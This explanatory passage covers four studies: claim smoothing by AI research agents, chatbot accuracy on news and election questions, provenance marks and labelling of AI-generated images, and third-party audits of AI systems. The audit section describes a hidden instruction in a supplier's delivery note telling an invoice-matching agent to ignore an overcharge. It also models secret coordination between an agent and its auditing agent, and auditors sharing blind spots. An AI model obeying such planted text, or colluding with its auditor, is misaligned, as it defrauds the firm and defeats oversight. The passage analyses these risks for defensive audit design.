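The strength test is harder to automate because the evidence against a claim may be further down the page or in another source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines a smoothed claim as one that draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, is at least partly supported by some of it, but is stronger or broader overall than the evidence allows.

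Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI model searches all the pages the report cites for supporting evidence, and another looks for limits, conditions and contrary findings. Software groups this evidence by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material and 4 or more as severe.

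For the invoicing sentence, the second search would turn up the small Danish sample and the extra accounts staff. The claim would probably score 3 or 4.

These are the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets they used:

| System | Material smoothing (3 or more) | Severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
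| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

In some claims, the agent extended a result from one setting to all settings. In others, it combined separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested, such as that three ways of saving computing time would work together, or it described an open problem as solved. Asking which of two approaches was more promising seemed to encourage overstatement, because the agent dropped qualifications to justify its choice.

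The levels of material smoothing are less certain than the large differences between systems. A person who scored 73 of the claims agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's findings of material smoothing. The researchers also picked questions that required combining many sources, so simple factual questions should produce less of it.

One cause is that agents cite pages they have read little of. Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search extracts, typically about 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full text of the cited pages and told them to match their wording to the evidence, material smoothing fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. The manager could try supplying the documents and asking for the limits of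 each finding.

### News questions put to four assistants

In the largest check by human experts, journalists graded AI assistants' answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. They collected about 3,000 answers, and the main results come from 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions.

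The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of these answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent, and 14 percent gave too little context.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
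| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing accounts for most of the gap. On accuracy alone, the four assistants were almost level, at 18 to 22 percent.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025), oversimplifies the study's findings. Its headline says that assistants misrepresent news 45 percent of the time, but that figure includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing source or too little context.

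These rates no longer describe the products people use, because developers have since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in the 2025 round, even though the BBC had used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round.

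The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures, so apparently no repeat had come out by then.

### Voting questions put to seven chatbots

In a more recent check, Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features on questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026. The questions were copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races.

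In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, as Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9 percent of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

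Assistants can also fail by not answering, which a count of wrong answers does not include. When the testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of the replies were refusals, error messages or blanks, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) covered the study for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pressed. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft gave only a general statement, according to Bot Mutiny.

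### What people and software can judge

Expert graders can judge whether an answer is true, regardless of what the cited page says. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants in the EBU study still named him as pope. A judge model that compared such an answer with an article published before his death would have passed it. The journalists who graded the answers also noticed when Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence in a serious answer about Elon Musk.

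But experts are slow, and they disagree about what counts as significant. The two people who scored smoothing gave identical scores to only 58 percent of the claims, although their scores were within a point of each other on 96 percent. Experts may also have an interest in the result. The EBU's graders worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act.

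Software can compare thousands of sentences with their sources and repeat the test after every update, but its mistakes do not cancel out. If b is the true share of bad citations, and a judge model catches a share s of them and wrongly fails a share f of the good ones, the reported failure rate is

b · s + (1 − b) · f

Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of bad citations and wrongly fails 10 percent of good ones. If 20 percent of citations are bad, it fails 26 percent of all citations. If an update to the assistant cuts the share of bad citations to 5 percent, the judge still fails 14 percent, and most of the citations it fails are good. Checking a sample of its verdicts by hand is therefore most important when few of the assistant's citations are bad. Hirsch and colleagues did this for 50 sentences, and their automated labels matched the human ones in 76 percent of cases.

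### How the questions change the rate

The EBU figures vary fivefold between questions, even with the same assistants and graders. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and contested opinions. A tester could get almost any average between those two figures by choosing more questions of one kind or the other.

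Voting questions are hard because deadlines and procedures differ between states and localities and change with each election, as the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains. A page that is correct for last year or a neighboring county therefore gives a wrong answer.

Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers across all its election questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of election answers contained at least one factual error. The two tests used different questions and partly different sets of chatbots, and they may have counted different things as errors.

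An error rate is also of little use unless it is compared with the error rate of what people would use instead. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions containing foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots mostly rejected the false claims and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who gives up a chatbot because of its error rate and instead reads whatever tops the search results may end up with more false information.

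## Origin marks on AI-generated images and video

An origin mark is provenance information that travels with an image or video and identifies the tool that made it. Suppose the purchasing manager's supplier wants to postpone a delivery, and a photo of its warehouse under a metre of water, which somebody made with ChatGPT, appears in the manager's social media feed. The manager is unlikely to notice by looking that the photo is AI-generated. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 people asked to tell real photos from carefully chosen AI-generated ones were right 54 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing.

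The file left ChatGPT with a signed record of its origin and an invisible watermark. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found both in files from OpenAI's tools in September 2026. Either could warn the manager, but only if it is still in the file when somebody checks.

### How software builds the signed record

The signed record follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies set up in 2021. The record is called a manifest, and the public name for the system is Content Credentials. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, describe its parts. For the flood picture, the process goes roughly like this:

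1. OpenAI's software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them records that a generative AI model created the image.
2. The software calculates a hash of the image data and stores it in another assertion. This binds the manifest to one file.
3. It combines the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with OpenAI's private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to OpenAI.
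5. A timestamp service adds proof of the signing date.

Suppose the picture's maker then darkens the sky in an Adobe program. The image no longer matches the first hash, so the program adds a second manifest and signs it with Adobe's key. This manifest contains a new hash, a list of the edits and a link to the first manifest. Anyone who opens the file in checking software can follow the chain back to ChatGPT. If the maker instead uses a program that ignores C2PA but leaves the old manifest in place, the software will report that the image has changed since OpenAI signed it, but not how.

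A valid signature shows who made a statement about the file, not that the pictured event happened. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a specification for adding a named person or organisation, explains that the signer is normally the company whose software or device produced the manifest, not the photographer. If the supplier printed the fake flood and photographed the print with a camera that signs its pictures, the manifest would be valid and every statement in it could be true, because the camera did take that picture on that day.

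### How an invisible watermark differs

A manifest is stored alongside the image data, so anyone can delete it without touching the picture. A watermark is in the pixels. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI's files also carried in the September test, uses two neural networks. An encoder makes small changes to a finished image, and a decoder looks for those changes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe training the two together to minimise

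average of [loss(decoder(T(encoder(x))), "marked") + loss(decoder(T(x)), "unmarked")]

where x is an image and T is a random edit such as a crop, a rotation or a colour filter. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The encoder must also keep the visible difference between the original and the marked image below a set limit. Relaxing that limit would make the watermark easier to detect and let it hold more data, but people would start to see it.

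Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version for outside partners on 10,000 images and 30 kinds of everyday edit. They set the decoder to raise a false alarm on 0.1 percent of unmarked images. It found 99.98 percent of watermarks after edits of random strength and 98 percent after the harshest combinations of edits. The best of seven rival models found 91 percent and 56 percent, respectively. At that false alarm rate, a social network that checked 100 million real photos would wrongly flag 100,000.

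The watermark also carries 136 bits of data, which can identify the model or point to a stored record. These bits are more fragile than the watermark itself. After random edits, the decoder read 99.6 percent of them correctly, or about one error in every two images. After the harshest combinations of edits, it read 89 percent correctly, or about 14 wrong bits per image. Repeating the data within the watermark, which the test did not do, can correct some errors. Still, a checker may sometimes learn that an image is AI-generated without learning which model made it.

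These results cover ordinary edits, but a determined attacker can use another AI model to redraw the picture and remove the watermark, or try to forge a watermark on a real photo. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make such attacks require a lot of resources.

### Finding a lost manifest

If a picture has lost its manifest, a copy of the manifest may still exist in a database. An AI company can calculate a fingerprint, a compact description of how a picture looks, for every picture it generates and store it with the manifest. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint changes only slightly when someone crops or recompresses the picture, so software can search the database for the nearest match and return its manifest.

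A fingerprint search can return the wrong picture as its nearest match, and Gowal and colleagues note that such errors increase as the database grows. Storage costs may also lead a company to keep fingerprints only for a limited time. A watermark that contains an identifier can be a more reliable way to find the stored manifest.

| | Manifest in the file | Invisible watermark | Stored fingerprint |
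|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Survives | Survives | Matches |
| Crop or recompression | Hash no longer matches | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| Screenshot, or upload that deletes metadata | Lost | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| Another AI model redraws the picture | Lost | May be lost | May match |
| What a checker needs | A list of trusted signers | The right decoder | Access to the database |

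Microsoft's technical report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) modelled 60 combinations of the three methods under attack. Only 20 gave high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. All 20 involved either a valid manifest that matched the file or a watermark that led to a stored manifest. Microsoft recommends that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave fingerprint matches to forensic specialists.

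### From the upload to the feed

Origin marks help most people only if the platform reads the mark and displays a label. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

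At about the same time, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tracked one clip from OpenAI's video app Sora. All eight platforms removed its manifest. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and its label ("Altered or synthetic content") did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the best still missed a third of them. IPTC, the standards body for news media, found that mismatched formats caused much of the trouble. OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA manifest, and Meta used a simpler tag that IPTC had designed.

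| Platform | Recognised OpenAI's files | Recognised Google's files | Recognised Meta's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed the files from one of three companies, which would explain why both scored 67 percent. These failures did not involve forgery. Meta helps run the C2PA coalition, but its generator did not write C2PA manifests and Instagram did not seem to read them. To fix this, IPTC suggests that every generator write both kinds of mark.

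The most recent test had a different top performer. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms and checked for labels 24 hours later. YouTube received only the eight videos, which brought the total to 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61 percent).

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
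|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram labelled everything from OpenAI and Google this time, so it has probably started to read their marks. But with at most two files per tool, a single change at one company can greatly alter these figures. YouTube recognised all of OpenAI's files in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September. If the flood picture were posted on Instagram, the manager would probably see a label, or at least find one in the post's description. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files.

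Platforms still remove most marks after reading them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the manifests were gone, though Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect the marks they look for. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the file. If someone downloads the flood picture from a platform other than TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the file may therefore have no manifest.

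Uploading a fresh file from a known tool is also the easy case. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of the researchers examined 400 posts by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered pictures that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of these carried a label. The researchers counted a post only if they could see clear signs of fakery, so they probably missed the best fakes, and it is unknown how many of the missed fakes had labels.

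### What viewers make of a label

An "AI-generated" label describes how a picture was made, but people also use it to judge whether the story is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU news posts with either real photos or AI-generated images and asked whether each claim was true. A control group saw no labels. The other groups saw labels on the AI-generated images, and the labeling in one of these groups included deliberate mistakes.

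| Post | Accuracy in the groups that saw labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | Higher |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Lower |
| False claim, real photo | Lower |
| True claim, real photo | No clear difference |

Labels helped only slightly with AI-generated images. People correctly rejected false claims shown with these images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But people also became more likely to believe false claims next to real photos. On a standard scale of how well people separate true claims from false ones, where zero means no ability, the score fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. The drop was slight and only just statistically significant, but the labels were meant to raise the score.

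Research on fact-checking warnings has found a similar effect, known as the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), posts without warnings gain credibility when others carry them, even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. On a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes, the other two thirds may seem more credible as a result. Labelling only some copies of the same item is worse still. In June 2025 Meta's Oversight Board called the company's failure to label every copy of a manipulated clip "incoherent and unjustifiable" (Euronews, 2025).

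Labels can also cast doubt on real pictures. Suppose someone photographs a flooded warehouse and uses an AI tool to remove a rubbish bin from the picture. The photo's manifest will accurately record an AI edit, and anyone who wants to deny the flood can point to it. Microsoft's report describes an attacker who makes this kind of edit deliberately to discredit a real image, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). A label that described the edit would help more than one that only mentioned AI.

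Platforms can instead warn people that a post may mislead them, whatever tool made it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues in which both these warnings and AI-origin labels reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that gave only the AI origin had little effect on people's intention to share or otherwise engage with the posts, and the warnings were better suited to discouraging sharing. Platforms can't generate these warnings from a manifest, because somebody has to judge whether the post is misleading.

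### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

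The same article requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. It does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, who may account for much of what appears on social media. A supplier that posted the flood picture to excuse a late delivery would have to disclose that it was made with AI, but a private person who posted it as a joke might not.

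The law requires less of platforms than of AI companies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do it. Rijsbosch and colleagues read this as a clear expectation but not a direct duty. A voluntary code on marking and labelling, which the European Commission completed in June 2026, hasn't changed this. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that the rules only encourage platforms to preserve other companies' marks. It also quotes the human rights group WITNESS, which wants labels to include a file's history as well as the fact that AI made it.

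California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the start of August 2026, and the state rewrote it within two months. The new law, SB 1000, has applied since 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the main changes for companies that make generative AI available to the public in California:

- The act now covers them whatever their size. Before, it covered only systems with more than a million monthly users.
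- They must still embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio where technically feasible. It must identify the company, the system and the time, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.
- They must offer a free tool that checks for their own marks, which replaces a duty to offer an "AI detection tool".
- They no longer have to offer users the option of a visible label.

Minor changes such as cropping don't count as AI alterations. A screenshot removes a manifest, so a manifest alone would hardly meet the requirement on removal. This pushes companies towards watermarks. A 2025 amendment extended the act to large platforms and camera makers, with the platforms' duties starting on 1 January 2027.

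### People who mean to deceive

Anyone determined to fool the manager can avoid all these marks. They can use a generator that doesn't add any, or run an open model on their own computer and switch the marking off. In October 2025 The Washington Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a manifest nor a visible watermark. Luma, one of the ten tools in the September test, added only a visible logo, which anyone can crop or paint out. Detectors aren't fully reliable either. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those.

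This is a strong objection to treating an unmarked picture as real, and laws on marking can't fully answer it, because people who break other laws will break these too. It is a weaker objection to marking itself, since many misleading pictures are made as jokes or advertisements by people who never thought of removing a mark, and spread because others take them seriously.

The other reply is that marks can authenticate images from honest sources, even if they never expose dishonest ones. Wersényi and Koech describe this as moving the burden of proof from the viewer to the producer. A news agency whose cameras sign every photo can show that a picture of a flood came from one of its cameras and that nobody has altered it since. This helps counter both fakes and people who dismiss real pictures as fake.

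Hardly any pictures have this protection so far. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a crawl that had checked 6,845 images by July 2026 and found manifests on 15, or 0.22 percent. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website and OpenAI had signed six, so few can have been authenticated news photos. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, a fault that websites often cause by recompressing pictures.

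As long as 998 of every 1,000 images have no manifest, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing one. If nearly every genuine news photo had a manifest, viewers would have reason to suspect images without one. But they would then also suspect witnesses with old phones and people who delete identifying data for their own safety.

The manager can get some of the benefit now by asking the supplier to send the original file directly, so that no platform strips any manifest from it. If the supplier's camera signs its photos, a valid manifest would show which device took the picture and when. The manager would still need to ask the insurer or a neighbouring firm whether there was a flood.

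## Third-party audits: independence, access and findings

Outsiders cannot easily check a vendor's claims about its AI assistant because the vendor keeps the test results, the model's instructions and the records of past failures in-house. A third-party auditor can examine this material and publish a conclusion that customers can use without seeing it themselves.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose the vendor of the contract assistant hires an auditor. The audit has five parts:

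- The criteria are the standard that the auditor applies, for example that the assistant states the payment, liability and termination terms correctly at least 98 times in 100.
- The scope is what the opinion covers, such as the September version of the assistant, used on English supply contracts of up to 50 pages.
- Access is what the vendor lets the auditor see and do.
- The evidence might be the assistant's answers on a random sample of 149 contracts.
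- The opinion is the auditor's conclusion, with a statement of how sure the auditor is.

Buyers mostly see the auditor's opinion, which can be true but useless if another part of the audit is weak. For example, an auditor who lets the vendor choose the contracts used to test an AI assistant may truthfully report that the assistant got them all right, even if it makes mistakes on others.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits more strictly for the companies that build the most advanced models. The auditor must check the developer's safety and security claims, measure its systems and practices against relevant standards, and have deep access to non-public information, so a benchmark that anyone could run does not qualify.

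### Models, products and companies

A model audit tests what the model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can write working attack code. A product audit also covers everything around the model, including its instructions, harness, tools and safety filters, because a model that reads contracts well is little help if the harness passes it only the first 31 pages. A company audit also covers how managers decide on releases, how well the company protects its models from theft, and which systems only its staff use.

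Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from one part. A clean result for a model, for example, does not show that the company followed its own rules when releasing it. The same error can occur across a supply chain. The contract assistant's vendor may well rent its model from a larger developer, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

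### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same favourable conclusion can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose labelling every audit of a frontier developer with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
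| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the system, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The complete models, training data, records of computing use and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
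| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and short-notice inspections | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks |

After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily have missed an ability that takes skilled prompting to bring out, and would know nothing about a second system that the company never mentioned. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads its release records and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not sophisticated fraud.

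An AAL-3 audit should reveal most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is meant for parties who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that have, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so their claims about the faults these levels would detect are predictions. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from a larger market for audits.

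### Grading independence

An auditor can satisfy every conflict-of-interest rule and still share the weaknesses of the system under audit. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to match invoices with purchase orders, and a supplier sends a delivery note containing a hidden instruction to ignore an overcharge. If the auditor checks the agent's work with a second agent built on the same model, the instruction will probably work on both.

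*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes giving each audit three grades for independence instead of calling it independent or not.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the system share | What evidence the auditor uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
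| 1 | A second team under the same management | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the same model version | Logs that the operator or provider could rewrite |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | Signed logs, with checkpoints that an outsider holds |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and anyone can repeat the key checks | Records from attested hardware, which also exposes fabricated entries |

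An audit's overall grade is its lowest individual grade. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor runs the same model as the system (0) and reads only the agent's own account (0), the audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone seeking an undeserved favorable opinion needs to exploit only one weak point. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion.

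Auditors must state separately what each record covers, because even a signed log with the top grade may omit events.

### Why adding similar auditors helps so little

The cost of sharing components depends on the correlation between the two parties' mistakes, written ρ. If the system and the auditor each miss a share p of faults, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each misses 20 percent, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Out of 100 faults:

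| Correlation | The system misses | The auditor catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

At a correlation of 1, the auditor misses exactly the faults that the system misses and so adds nothing.

A company might respond by running many copies of the auditor. For n auditors whose mistakes all have correlation ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent auditors is

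n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When auditors' results have a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are worth 1.33 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. The number never reaches 2 because the variance of their average result stays above half the variance of a single auditor's result, which is the level two independent auditors would reach. If the auditors were all independent, the variance would shrink towards zero as their number grew.

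Using models from different companies reduces the correlation but does not remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored text, so the figure for audits might differ.

The formula for equivalent auditors describes the panel's average, so it doesn't give the chance that every member misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that chance for nine reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults, with the same correlation of 0.44. If the correlation comes from a blind spot that all the reviewers share, 4.6 percent of faults get past all nine, and adding reviewers hardly helps. If it exists because some faults are harder to spot, only 0.9 percent get past all nine, and the figure keeps falling as the panel grows. The correlation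 between pairs of reviewers is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### What the model of independence predicts

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits of the invoice agent would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. They consider four kinds of fault: hidden instructions, duplicate invoices, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditing agent. The last column gives each audit's result for the kind of fault it handles worst.

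| Audit | Grades (control, sharing, evidence) | Overall grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, signed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Grade 2 on everything | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Internal team, no shared AI components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, no shared AI components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

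The paper's abstract gives a figure of 5.9 percent for the internal team with the same model family. The paper's model predicts this figure for hidden instructions and duplicate invoices. It predicts zero for the other two kinds of fault, because ordinary logs would not reveal them.

These figures come from a mathematical model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements. For the 5.9 percent, they assumed that 90 percent of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, so the auditor catches only 9.9 percent of the faults that the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60 percent of what it catches, which gives 5.9 percent. Other plausible values give results from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The model also leaves out any testing that the human team does itself, so its estimate is probably too low for a good internal audit department.

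The table also shows a weakness of the overall grade. The internal team with different AI components gets an overall grade of 1 but finds more than the audit with a 2 on everything. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades. Hiring an outside auditor may achieve little if the auditor's tools run on the same model as the system being audited.

Existing rules cover control of the auditor much more than shared components or evidence. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard regulates these bodies' impartiality but does not address the other two kinds of independence. A certificate from such a body is also a finding about a company's procedures, so the manager could take it as evidence that the vendor has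 a process for handling errors, but not that the assistant makes few errors.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

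The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 80 of 200 men (40 percent) and 45 of 150 women (30 percent), the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how, five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have published the audit where the students didn't find it. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output replaces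 human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason to withhold it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an unfavourable audit could help someone bring a larger discrimination case. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or the employers with worse results may not have published them.

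The auditors had limited access. Most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or how the tool works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one.

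The city also did little to check the audits that employers published. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 review of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency found one problem in 32 published audits, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the test complaints that the comptroller's staff phoned in to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

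The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it had more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making was one of its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Neither change gives the public a list of employers that use these tools, which anyone would need to measure compliance.

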